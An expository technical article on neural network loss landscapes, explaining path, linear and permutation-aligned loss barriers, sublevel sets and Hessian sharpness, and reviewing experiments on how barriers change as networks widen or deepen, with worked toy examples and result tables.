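# How loss barriers and test error change as neural networks get wider

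## What are a loss barrier, a flat minimum and an overparameterised network?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the outputs on a set of examples move closer to the right answers. The loss measures how far the outputs are from those answers. The loss landscape is a surface whose height at each setting of the weights is the loss. Training moves downhill on this surface, and the setting of the weights where it ends is called a solution. The width of a network is the number of neurons in each layer, and it affects both the shape of the landscape and the solutions that training finds.

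These landscapes are not convex. A convex surface is shaped like a bowl, so every way down leads to the same lowest level. A non-convex surface can have many separate hollows, and a method that only steps downhill could end in a poor one. Finding the lowest point is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for solving every instance of the problem. Yet simple downhill methods do not seem to get stuck when a network is much larger than its training data require, and this puzzle motivated Nguyen (2019), *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*. Large networks also often do better than small ones on new examples, although textbook statistics suggests that they should memorise the training set and fail elsewhere. According to Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, classical theory still explains neither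 fact.

One possible explanation is that extra neurons lower the loss barriers between solutions and make the minima flatter. Whether that is true depends a good deal on how a loss barrier is defined.

### Loss, error and size

For a network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ and $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a correct answer $y_i$, the training loss is the average

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),$$

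where $\ell$ scores a single answer. In classification $\ell$ is usually the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the right class a high probability. The error is cruder: it is the share of examples that the network puts in the wrong class. Test loss and test error are the same two quantities on examples that played no part in training, and a network with low test error generalises well.

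The number of weights in a network grows with its width, at a rate that depends on the architecture. In a two-layer network with $d$ inputs, $H$ hidden neurons and $K$ outputs, each hidden neuron has $d$ incoming weights and a constant term, and each output has $H$ incoming weights and a constant term, so the total is $(d+1)H+(H+1)K$. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained such networks on 4,000 images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels and 10 classes. Their networks had $795H+10$ weights, so doubling the width roughly doubles the number of weights. In a deep network, most of the weights are between hidden layers, and two neighbouring layers of width $H$ have $H^2$ connections, so a width multiplier of 4× gives about 16 times as many weights. The same is true of convolutional image networks, where width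 means the number of channels. *Wide Residual Networks* (2016) reports that the parameter count grows linearly with depth and quadratically with the widening factor.

The interpolation threshold is the network size at which training error first reaches about zero. A network with one output should need about as many weights as examples to reach it, and a network with $K$ outputs about $K$ times as many. In the digit experiment, that is 40,000 weights, or a width of about 50, and Belkin and colleagues observed the threshold there. A network well beyond the threshold is overparameterised. Test error often peaks near the threshold and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

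Some large networks are not overparameterised. By the same rule, a network would need about a billion weights to be overparameterised on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in a thousand classes. Many of the networks trained on it by 2018 had fewer. Language models are even further below the threshold. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) gives counts for 257 of them, and the median dense model with between 10 and 100 billion weights was trained on about 210 tokens (word fragments) per weight. Each token is a target to predict, so such a model has far fewer weights than targets even though it is very wide. It also has fewer neurons than training examples, so theorems that assume the opposite do not cover it.

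### The path barrier and the linear barrier

Suppose two training runs, from different random starts, end at solutions $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. The path barrier is the least climb that any route between them requires:

$$B_{\text{path}}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\min_{\gamma}\,\max_{0\le t\le 1}L(\gamma(t))\;-\;\max\{L(\theta_A),L(\theta_B)\}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a continuous path from $\theta_A$ to $\theta_B$. The first term is the highest loss along the path, minimised over all such paths. This value is the saddle height, because the highest point on the best path is like a mountain pass, where the loss falls in both directions along the path and rises to the sides. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) searches for such paths in image classifiers. The second term depends on convention. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape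 Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) subtracts the higher of the two endpoint losses, as the formula above does, so a path whose loss never exceeds that value has no barrier.

Nobody can check every path through a space of a million dimensions, so the peak of the path a search finds is only an upper bound on the saddle height. A low peak is therefore strong evidence that the saddle is low, but a high one may only mean that the search was poor. Draxler and colleagues made use of the fact that paths can be joined end to end. If the path from A to B peaks at a loss of 0.22 and the path from B to C at 0.21, then some path from A to C peaks no higher than 0.22.

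Straight lines cannot be glued in this way, and the linear barrier is a much stricter test. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define it as

$$B_{\text{lin}}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big)-\alpha L(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

The weights $\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B$ are a blend of the two solutions, and at $\alpha=\tfrac12$ they are the plain average. The formula compares the loss of each blend with the same blend of the two endpoint losses. When the result is about zero, the solutions have linear mode connectivity. An earlier definition by Frankle and colleagues, which papers such as *BUMP* (2026) still use, instead subtracts the plain average of the endpoint losses at every $\alpha$. The two definitions agree when the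 endpoint losses are equal, but otherwise the earlier one can give a positive barrier where the loss has no bump. For example, if the loss rises linearly from 0.10 to 0.20, the earlier definition gives a barrier of 0.05, while the formula above gives zero.

Suppose two solutions have losses of 0.10 and 0.20, and the network halfway between them has a loss of 0.50. The line joining the two losses is at 0.15 at the midpoint, so the linear barrier there is 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. Now suppose a curved path between the same solutions has a maximum loss of 0.22, and no other path has a lower maximum. The path barrier is measured from the higher endpoint, so it is 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.02. If we also measured the linear barrier from the higher endpoint, it would be 0.30, so published barriers can differ partly because they use different baselines. In this example, most of the difference remains when the baseline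 is the same, because the curved path avoids the high-loss region that the straight line crosses.

The loss $L$ in these formulas can also be a test loss or an error rate, and the choice matters because a pair of networks can have a barrier in loss but almost none in error. Entezari and colleagues use training loss unless they say otherwise, and usually evaluate only the midpoint, having found that this changes the result by less than 0.0001. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of independently trained wide networks and found that test accuracy was close to that of the originals, while test loss was clearly higher. This can happen because multiplying all of a network's output scores by the same positive number changes its confidence, and hence its cross-entropy, but not which class scores highest.

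### Reordering the neurons

The third kind of barrier depends on a symmetry. A network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{H}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the incoming weights and constant term of neuron $j$, $a_j$ holds its outgoing weights, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If neurons 3 and 7 trade places and each takes all its weights along, the function stays exactly the same, although the list of weights, and so the position in the landscape, is different. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, trace the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. In deeper networks it holds for each hidden layer separately. A layer of 50 neurons has 50! orders, about $3\times10^{64}$, and two training runs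 have no reason to settle on the same one.

Reordering a network's hidden neurons doesn't change its function, but it can create a loss barrier on the straight line between the original and reordered weights. In a small example, the networks have two hidden ReLU neurons and no constant terms, and the task is to output 1 for the inputs $x=1$ and $x=-1$, with squared loss averaged over the two. Network A has incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, 1), so its first neuron is active for the positive input and its second for the negative one. Network B has the same neurons in the opposite order, with incoming weights (−1, 1) and the same outgoing weights. Both networks compute $|x|$ and have zero loss. Halfway between them, the incoming weights are (0, 0), so the output is 0 everywhere and the loss is 1. The linear barrier between them is therefore 1.

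The best curved path in this tiny network has a barrier of ½, which is lower than the straight line's. The barrier can't be lower because somewhere along any path the first neuron's incoming weight has to pass through zero, and there the other neuron can fit only one of the two inputs. Adding a third neuron whose outgoing weight is zero in both networks lowers the path barrier to zero, because the spare neuron can replace each of the other two in turn while they swap roles. The loss along the straight line still peaks at 1, so the linear barrier is unchanged.

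The aligned linear barrier corrects for the order before drawing the line:

$$B_{\text{align}}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\min_{\pi}B_{\text{lin}}\big(\theta_A,\pi(\theta_B)\big),$$

where $\pi$ runs over all reorderings of neurons within the hidden layers. In the toy example, swapping B's neurons turns B into A and the barrier vanishes. For real networks no one can try every order, so researchers use matching algorithms that look for a good one, and the value they report is again an upper bound. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that in wide enough networks most solutions have an aligned linear barrier of about zero.

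### Sublevel sets

Theorems about path barriers are usually stated in terms of sublevel sets. The sublevel set at height $\lambda$ contains every weight setting whose loss is at most $\lambda$. It is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous path that stays inside the set. When the sublevel sets are connected at every height, every path barrier is zero, because any two solutions can be joined by a path along which the loss never exceeds the higher of their two losses.

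If every sublevel set is connected, the loss has no strict local minimum that isn't global. A strict local minimum is a point whose loss is lower than that of every other point close by. Suppose such a point has loss $\lambda$ and some other setting has a lower loss. Both belong to the sublevel set at height $\lambda$, but any path between them must first cross the local minimum's immediate surroundings, where every loss is above $\lambda$. Every such path therefore leaves the set, so the set is not connected. Freeman and Bruna (2016) use this result to analyse ReLU networks in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*. They also note that the converse fails, because separate minima may all be equally good. For example, the two-neuron network above has two perfect solutions, which lie in disconnected parts of the sublevel set at heights below ½.

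The word "strict" matters here because, as *Is the Skip Connection Provable to Reform the Neural Network Loss Landscape?* (2020) points out, a bad flat plateau can exist even when every sublevel set is connected. In ReLU networks, flat stretches are normal. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and constant term while halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, so unless the loss penalises large weights, a solution with any working neuron lies on a curve of equal loss and cannot be a strict minimum. Connectedness guarantees that a path to a global minimum exists, but, as Nguyen notes, it does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches one from every start.

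### The Hessian and sharpness

Flatness describes how the loss changes around a single solution, whereas a barrier describes how it changes between two. The slope of the loss is about zero at a solution, so flatness depends on how quickly the slope changes as one moves away. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, contains these rates of change. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in weight space, and the corresponding eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. A step of length $r$ along a direction with eigenvalue $h$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12hr^2$. For a step of 0.1, that is 0.5 when $h=100$ and 0.005 when $h=1$. Sharpness often means the largest eigenvalue, and a flat minimum is one where this eigenvalue is small.

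Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe trained networks as typically having a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. Some of those near zero arise because the network has more weights than targets, where the number of targets is the number of examples times the number of outputs. With squared loss, according to *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022), the number of non-zero eigenvalues in an overparameterised network depends on the number of targets rather than the number of weights. The digit network at width 100 has 79,510 weights and 40,000 targets, so at least 39,510 directions have no curvature at a solution that fits the data exactly. Widening the network adds more such directions, but that alone does not lower the largest eigenvalue.

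Sharpness can change while the function stays the same, and measuring barriers between fixed endpoints does not remove this weakness. For example, a single ReLU neuron with incoming weight $w$ and outgoing weight $a$ that should output 1 for the input 1 has loss $\tfrac12(aw-1)^2$. Every positive pair with $aw=1$ is a perfect solution, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian there is $a^2+w^2$. This is 2 at $w=a=1$ and about 100 at $w=10$, $a=0.1$, although the two networks give the same output for every input. Anyone claiming that wide networks have flatter minima has to explain how they deal with this.

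### Three separate claims

The geometric explanation combines three claims: barriers shrink, minima flatten and test error falls as networks get wider. The first is itself several claims, because the path barrier can vanish while the linear barrier stays high. The first also doesn't settle the second. Networks A and B in the toy example have a linear barrier of 1 between them but exactly the same curvatures, because reordering neurons only reorders the rows and columns of the Hessian.

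Barriers and flatness are even less closely tied to test error. A training-loss barrier and the sharpness of the training loss depend only on the network and the training examples, so replacing the test set would change neither. Entezari and colleagues also observe that overparameterised networks can behave alike on the training data and very differently on other inputs. Widening a network changes its barriers, curvature, parameter count and test error all at once, so testing whether low barriers or flat minima explain good generalisation requires comparing networks of the same width that differ in barrier or flatness.

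## Does the lowest path between two solutions get lower as networks widen?

The saddle height between two solutions, measured in training loss, usually falls as networks get wider. The path barrier, which is the saddle height minus the training loss at the solutions, changes less regularly because the loss at the solutions falls too. When Draxler and colleagues compared networks of different widths, most of the fall in saddle height came from the lower loss at the solutions. Such comparisons also depend on how well the researchers searched for low paths.

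### How researchers find low paths

The straight line between two independently trained networks usually crosses a region of high loss. The search methods begin with that line and bend it.

Freeman and Bruna call their method Dynamic String Sampling. They choose a ceiling for the loss and train two networks from different random starts until both reach it. Next they take the network halfway along the straight line between the two and train it until its loss is also below the ceiling. The path now has two straight pieces that meet at this network, which is called a "bead". If the loss still rises above the ceiling somewhere on a piece, they add a bead to that piece in the same way, and they stop when the whole string lies below the ceiling. A finished string shows that the two networks are connected at that loss level, but Freeman and Bruna stress that an unfinished one doesn't settle whether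 they are connected. Because the computation can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, the user has to choose when to stop trying.

They managed to join every pair they tried, except one counterexample they had built to fail. The tasks were fitting polynomials, recognising digits, classifying small photographs from CIFAR-10 and predicting the next word of a text. They measured loss on held-out data, so the paths have low test loss. When the loss ceiling was lower, the strings needed more beads and became longer relative to the straight-line distance. On CIFAR-10, they were already strongly bent at a test accuracy of 80%. The experiments don't compare widths.

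Draxler and colleagues used the nudged elastic band, which chemists developed to work out how molecules change shape. It places a row of networks, called pivots, between the two solutions, and moves each pivot downhill at right angles to the path. The force on pivot $p_i$ is

$$F_i=(g_i\cdot u_i)\,u_i-g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the training loss at that pivot and $u_i$ is a vector of length one that points along the path. The first term cancels the part of the downhill pull that runs along the path. Without it, pivots near the pass would slide down towards the two solutions, and the highest stretch of the path would have no pivots left on it. The algorithm evens out the spacing between pivots after each step.

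Draxler and colleagues started the search with few pivots. After every cycle, they checked the loss at nine points between each pair of neighbouring pivots, and added a pivot where it was well above the value expected from those two pivots. One search had 14 cycles and took about as much computation as training the network once. For one of their image classifiers, the highest loss on the path fell by a factor of five in the first four cycles and later halved when they reduced the step size. If they had stopped early, they would have reported a barrier several times too high.

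A third method trains a curve of a fixed shape. Draxler and colleagues credit Garipov and colleagues with finding low paths independently in 2018, also in image classifiers. In the simplest version, the path is two straight segments joined at a bend, and training adjusts the bend to lower the loss at randomly chosen points along the path. Barannikov, Voronkova and colleagues (2020), in *Loss Barcode*, tried both this and a version with many pivots, and found that the trained curves worked better with large models. But a path with one bend may be unable to follow a winding valley, and training lowers the average loss along the curve, not necessarily its peak.

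Even in the two-neuron network above, where the best path between networks A and B has a barrier of ½, an elastic band can fail to find that path. Everywhere on the straight line between A and B, the two incoming weights are equal and opposite and the two outgoing weights are equal. The task treats the inputs 1 and −1 alike, so the gradient has the same symmetry and every pivot keeps it. Both incoming weights must therefore pass through zero at the same point on the path. The output there is 0 for both inputs and the loss is 1, so the search gives a barrier of 1, twice the true value, however long it runs. Computing the gradient from one example at a time would break the symmetry and might let the band find a lower path.

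All these barriers are upper bounds, so if they rise or fall as networks widen, the height of the saddles may have changed, or only how hard it is to find low paths.

### Small networks that can be mapped

For very small networks, methods from chemistry come closer to mapping the full loss landscape. *Insights into machine learning models from chemical physics* (Niroomand, Dicks and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that first collects minima by repeatedly disturbing the weights and minimizing the loss again. It then looks for transition states, the mountain passes of the landscape, where the slope is zero and the Hessian has exactly one negative eigenvalue. By a theorem of Murrell and Laidler, the lowest path between two minima goes over such points, so a complete list of minima and transition states would give every saddle height exactly.

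Researchers can rarely be sure that the lists are complete, and a missing transition state makes a barrier look too high. The method is feasible for networks with up to perhaps 10,000 weights. In its standard form it also needs a loss with continuous second derivatives, which rules out ReLU networks.

*Energy landscapes for machine learning* (Ballard, Das and colleagues, 2017) gives counts for networks with three inputs, one hidden layer and four outputs. The networks were trained to predict which of four stable shapes a cluster of three atoms would settle into, given the starting distances between the atoms. These networks are tiny, with $8H+4$ weights for $H$ hidden neurons.

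| Hidden neurons | Weights | Minima found | Transition states found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 28 | 162 | 1,504 |
| 4 | 36 | 2,559 | 10,112 |
| 5 | 44 | 4,752 | 18,779 |
| 6 | 52 | 19,045 | 34,052 |

Doubling the width multiplied the number of minima by more than a hundred, but the number of minima doesn't show how high the barriers between them are. *Energy landscapes for a machine learning application to series data* (Ballard, Stevenson and colleagues, 2016) provides the early evidence on barriers, using the same kind of cluster. According to Draxler and colleagues' summary of that work, high barriers separated the minima of a network with three hidden neurons, and these barriers disappeared when more neurons were added.

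It is hard to know how far this carries over to larger networks. The loss that Ballard and colleagues mapped includes a penalty on large weights, and they found that a stronger penalty leaves fewer minima, so a fair comparison between widths would have to allow for the penalty. They also mapped a digit classifier with ten hidden neurons and about 8,000 weights, trained on 1,000 images. Its minima had similar training losses and formed a single funnel, meaning the landscape slopes towards one low region without high ridges on the way. Draxler and colleagues thought the network performed poorly, since it misclassified 14.8% of test images and even a linear classifier can get that down to 12%. Ballard and colleagues deliberately kept the network small to make the landscape easier to map, and they mapped it at only one width.

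*Archetypal landscapes for deep neural networks* (Verpoort and Lee, 2020) used the same approach to study the effects of the number of layers and the amount of data. Shallow networks, and networks with plenty of data, had funnel-shaped loss landscapes. Deep networks with little data had more minima, but these had similar losses and only low barriers between them. This resembles the early result on width, which also showed many minima and low ridges. Widening a network on fixed data also gives it more weights per training example, so one might expect a similar effect, but these findings are about depth and data.

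### A width comparison in image classifiers

Draxler and colleagues compared networks of different widths trained to classify photographs. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has the same number in a hundred classes. Each network had one convolutional layer with 12, 24, 36, 48 or 96 channels, up to eight times the narrowest width, followed by a hidden layer that always had 256 neurons. For each width, they trained ten networks from different random starts and searched for paths between them.

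The path barrier in the table below is the saddle height minus the average training loss at the solutions, calculated before rounding. The last two columns give the corresponding rises on test data, along paths the search chose for their low training loss.

| Dataset | Channels | Training loss at solutions | Saddle height | Path barrier | Rise in test loss | Rise in test error (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
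| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 0.095 | 0.06 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 24 | 0.440 | 0.539 | 0.099 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36 | 0.398 | 0.481 | 0.083 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48 | 0.375 | 0.433 | 0.058 | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96 | 0.332 | 0.390 | 0.058 | 0.02 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 1.617 | 1.903 | 0.286 | 0.11 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24 | 1.385 | 1.693 | 0.308 | 0.09 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36 | 1.267 | 1.580 | 0.313 | 0.08 | 3.0 |
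| CIFAR-100 | 48 | 1.198 | 1.500 | 0.303 | 0.07 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 96 | 1.055 | 1.330 | 0.276 | 0.06 | 2.8 |

Draxler and colleagues conclude that wider and deeper networks have lower saddles. Saddle height did fall with each increase in width on both datasets, but the barrier fell less consistently. On CIFAR-10 the barrier rose slightly, then fell, then levelled off, and was about 40% lower at 96 channels than at 12. On CIFAR-100 it rose, then fell, and finished only 4% below its starting value. Between the narrowest and the widest network, the fall in the solutions' own loss accounts for 85% of the fall in saddle height on CIFAR-10 and 98% on CIFAR-100.

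On CIFAR-100, the ratio of the saddle's loss to the solutions' loss even rose with each increase in width, from 1.18 at 12 channels to 1.26 at 96. Draxler and colleagues caution against reading much into such ratios, since the denominator approaches zero when a network fits its data perfectly. They also recorded the epoch, or pass through the training data, in which the training loss first dropped below the saddle height. On CIFAR-10 this was epoch 78 of 136 for the narrowest network and epoch 103 for the widest, and on CIFAR-100 it was 69 and 82. By this measure wider networks have lower saddles on both datasets, though the scale is uneven because the training loss drops sharply whenever the step size is cut.

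The rise in test loss along these paths shows the clearest trend with width. It shrank with every increase in width on both datasets, from 0.06 to 0.02 on one and from 0.11 to 0.06 on the other. The individual changes are rough because each rise is a difference between numbers rounded to two decimals, but the overall decline is too large to be due to rounding. The rise in test error also shrank overall, with one small reversal on each dataset.

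The precision of the training-loss barriers is unclear, because Draxler and colleagues report only that every standard deviation is below 10% of its value. For the widest network's saddle height on CIFAR-100, 10% would be 0.13, more than three times the entire spread of the five barriers. The real variation may be far smaller, but without it nobody can tell whether the rise from 0.286 to 0.313 is real, or the fall that follows.

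The averages probably also understate the barrier between a typical pair of solutions. Draxler and colleagues averaged over the set of nine links that connects all ten solutions with the lowest saddles. Suppose three solutions are linked in a chain, with saddles at 0.2 and 0.4. The average over the two links is 0.3. The path between the two end solutions crosses both saddles, so its highest point is 0.4, and the average over all three pairs is 0.33. The average over pairs is never below the average over links, and the difference could vary with width.

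These networks are also far from fitting their training data. Even with 96 channels, the loss at the solutions is 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 1.05 on CIFAR-100. If these losses were close to zero, saddle height and barrier would be nearly equal, so the choice between them would hardly matter.

### Depth and the nearly flat paths

Draxler and colleagues are better known for finding paths with almost no rise in training loss in deeper networks. These included ResNets, in which connections carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, and DenseNets, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. The first number in a ResNet's or DenseNet's name is its number of layers.

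| Network | Path barrier, CIFAR-10 | Path barrier, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 48 channels, 1 convolutional layer | 0.058 | 0.303 |
| 48 channels, 2 convolutional layers | 0.016 | 0.179 |
| 48 channels, 3 convolutional layers | 0.025 | 0.173 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.004 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.016 | 0.191 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.004 | 0.215 |
| ResNet-44 | 0.003 | 0.136 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.012 | 0.255 |
| DenseNet-40-12 | 0.004 | 0.071 |
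| DenseNet-100-12-BC | 0.002 | 0.017 |

The description "essentially no barriers" seems fair for CIFAR-10. Adding a second convolutional layer lowered the barrier from 0.058 to 0.016, but doubling the channels from 48 to 96 did not change it. The best DenseNet had a barrier of 0.002, compared with a loss of 2.3 for an untrained network.

On CIFAR-100, the description holds for the deeper DenseNet but fits the ResNets less well. ResNet-56 had a barrier of 0.255, nearly as high as the 0.276 of the one-layer network with 96 channels, and the loss at its saddle was seven times the loss at its solutions. Draxler and colleagues call the remaining gaps on CIFAR-100 small because they compare them with an untrained network's loss of 4.6. The barrier also showed no steady trend with depth, though the shallowest ResNet had the lowest barrier of the five and the deepest had the highest.

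The search may have missed lower paths for ResNet-56. Its barrier is well above that of ResNet-44 on both datasets, and Draxler and colleagues expected that better search settings would find lower paths. They had already used smaller batches of images in the search for the two deepest ResNets than for ResNet-20 and ResNet-32. Because the settings varied between networks, a jump in the barrier at one size is weak evidence about the loss landscape.

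On test data, the same path looks almost flat. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, test loss rose only from 1.64 to 1.66, while test error rose from 30.3% to 32.4%. This is probably because the solutions fit the training images, where their loss is 0.04, far better than they fit new ones. Moving away from a solution loosens that close fit, which raises the loss a lot on the training images but very little on images the network never fitted well.

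The ResNets differ in depth and the DenseNets in depth and design, so these comparisons don't test width. But the explanation that Draxler and colleagues offer would apply to both width and depth. If a network has spare capacity, small changes in many weights can offset a change in one, and a long series of such adjustments can lead from one solution to another while the loss stays low. Spare neurons provide that capacity, as the third neuron did in the toy example. Draxler and colleagues note that a spare layer can also provide it for a small logic problem.

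### Barcodes

A barrier between two solutions depends on which two are compared. Barannikov and colleagues instead describe a whole collection of minima by a barcode, which has one bar for each minimum. For a minimum $p$ with loss $L(p)$, define

$$h_p=\min_{\gamma}\,\max_{t}\,L(\gamma(t)),$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all paths that start at $p$ and end somewhere with a loss below $L(p)$. The bar runs from $L(p)$ up to $h_p$, so its length is the smallest climb that leads from $p$ to anything better. In other words, it is the lowest path barrier between $p$ and any lower minimum. The lowest minimum of all has nothing better to reach, and its bar is infinite.

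For example, suppose three minima have losses of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The saddle between the first two is at 0.30, the saddle between the second and third is at 0.22, and the direct route from the third to the first peaks at 0.40. The third minimum's bar runs from 0.20 to 0.22, a length of 0.02, because the path from it to the second peaks at 0.22. The second minimum's bar runs from 0.15 to 0.30, a length of 0.15, because the path from it to the first peaks at 0.30. The direct route from the third to the first doesn't affect the bars, because the route through the second peaks at only 0.30.

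The Topological Obstructions score, or TO-score, reduces the barcode to one number. It measures how far the barcode is from that of a landscape with a single minimum. This distance equals the length of the longest finite bar divided by $\sqrt2$, so the score reflects only the worst trap in the sample. In the example it is $0.15/\sqrt2\approx0.11$. The bars and the score depend only on loss values, so rescaling a ReLU network's weights in a way that preserves its function does not change either, even though it can change sharpness.

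Barannikov and colleagues estimate the bars by training a few networks, searching for paths between them and taking the lowest peaks they find. They report that the estimates stay fairly stable as they add more minima. Each bar is still only an upper bound, though, because the search can miss paths with lower peaks.

Their main width comparison uses CIFAR-10 and networks with a single convolutional layer of 32, 64 or 128 channels. The training loss at the saddles fell each time the channels doubled, and adding a convolutional layer lowered it faster. This trend is again in the loss at the saddle, which can fall even as the barrier between the saddle and the minima grows. The networks, including those with more layers, had about 7,000 to 117,000 weights, fewer than the 500,000 targets (50,000 images with ten outputs each), so none was overparameterised by the counting rule for the interpolation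 threshold.

In a second comparison, closer to modern practice, Barannikov and colleagues doubled the number of filters in every layer of a 56-layer network, once with connections that skip layers and once without them. The bars became shorter in both cases, which is evidence about the barrier itself, although it covers only one doubling. In the same experiments, increasing depth from 20 to 110 layers shortened the bars when the network had skip connections but lengthened them when it did not. In fully connected networks with 32 neurons per layer, trained on images of digits and clothing, both the bars and the TO-score shrank as depth increased from two to eight layers.

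Barannikov and colleagues also give a theorem for why widening should help. A narrow network can be copied into a wider one by adding neurons whose weights are all zero, which leaves its loss unchanged. Any path through the narrow landscape then exists in the wide one too, and the extra weights can only add more ways down. So when the wide network descends from a copied minimum, the minimum it reaches has a saddle no higher than the original's. The bar can still get longer, though. If widening lowers a minimum from 0.10 to 0.02 and its saddle from 0.30 to 0.28, the bar grows from 0.20 to 0.26. The theorem also applies to minima reached from copies of narrow solutions, whereas the wide networks in the experiments are trained from random starts.

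Barriers can differ a good deal between networks of the same width. Barannikov and colleagues trained small ResNets with 195,000 weights, some with a tiny constant step size and others with a larger one that they gradually reduced. Both kinds reached nearly zero training loss. On CIFAR-10 and on a collection of house-number photographs, the saddles between networks trained with the tiny step were always higher, and those networks also had lower test accuracy. If a study changes the training recipe as well as the width, readers could therefore mistake the effect of the recipe for an effect of width.

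The result hardest to reconcile with the idea that barriers vanish comes from a small language model with 10 million weights, which Barannikov and colleagues trained on 100 million text examples. Four runs with different random seeds ended at two distinct levels of training loss, and longer training did not lower the loss of the worse runs. A path search with five times the budget used to find the minima still left a large barrier between the two levels. Barannikov and colleagues suggest that a low path may be impossible to find in such models, or may not exist. The experiment supports the first possibility better than the second, since they searched only curves of a simple shape. They also list transformers, the type of network behind language models, among the architectures whose bars shrink with depth and width, but this experiment tested only one model size.

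They attribute the difficulty to the model having fewer weights than training examples. They cite earlier work by Yang and colleagues, where the loss landscapes of such models stayed poorly connected even when the embedding dimension, a transformer's counterpart of width, was large. If that is right, barriers may fall because there are more weights relative to the data, and a very wide language model trained on enough text could still have high barriers.

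## Does the straight line between two solutions get lower as networks widen?

The straight line between two solutions can be high even when a low curved path connects them. Baturin measured both in small networks with one hidden layer of 16 to 128 neurons. The height was the training loss plus a penalty on the outgoing weights, and Baturin set a ceiling for each pair so that both solutions were at or below it. In all 720 pairs, the best curved path rose at most 0.000017 above the ceiling. The straight line rose between 0.003 and 0.096 above it, with a median of 0.048, and the typical rise was more than twice the ceiling.

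None of the experiments below reorders one network's neurons to match the other's, so the barriers are plain linear barriers and not aligned ones.

### Width and depth in image classifiers

Entezari and colleagues made the broadest comparison of widths. They trained four kinds of network on four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs). The simplest was a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 8 to 32,768 neurons. The second was a shallow network with two convolutional layers of 8 to 1,024 channels. The two deep networks were VGG-16, a plain stack of 16 layers, with 16 to 128 channels, and ResNet-18, with 16 to 256 channels. Training stopped when the loss reached 0.01, or after 1,000 passes through the data (3,000 for the fully connected networks). At each width, they averaged the barrier over at least five pairs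 of networks.

In shallow fully connected and convolutional networks, the barrier first rose with width, then fell. It peaked at about the width at which the networks could just fit their training data. The fall began at smaller widths on MNIST and SVHN than on CIFAR, and at smaller widths in fully connected networks than in convolutional ones. Entezari and colleagues compare this shape to double descent in test error. In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the barrier stayed high at every width they tried, with no fall.

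Depth had the opposite effect to width. With 1,024 neurons per layer, the barrier between fully connected networks rose quickly as the number of hidden layers went from one to eight. The barrier for the shallow convolutional network also rose quickly as it went from two layers to eight. VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers and ResNets with 18 to 50 already had barriers near the maximum. Entezari and colleagues attribute the high barriers of VGG and ResNet to depth, because adding layers was enough to give simple networks high barriers.

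The table gives their barriers on training data. The fully connected network has one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, and the shallow convolutional network has 1,024 channels.

| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully connected | 0.017 | 0.317 | 0.486 | 0.797 |
| Shallow convolutional | 0.016 | 0.100 | 0.310 | 0.486 |
| VGG-16 | 0.896 | 0.879 | 0.898 | 0.989 |
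| ResNet-18 | 0.885 | 0.844 | 0.897 | 0.990 |

Entezari and colleagues call these training loss barriers, but their definition allows the "loss" to be an error rate, and the numbers look like error rates. The deep networks' barriers are almost exactly 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on CIFAR-100, which are the error rates for guessing among ten and a hundred equally common classes. In cross-entropy, guessing would give about 2.3 and 4.6 instead. The search code in their appendix also scores networks by the share of training images they misclassify. So the average of two deep networks that each fit the training data seems to do no better than chance.

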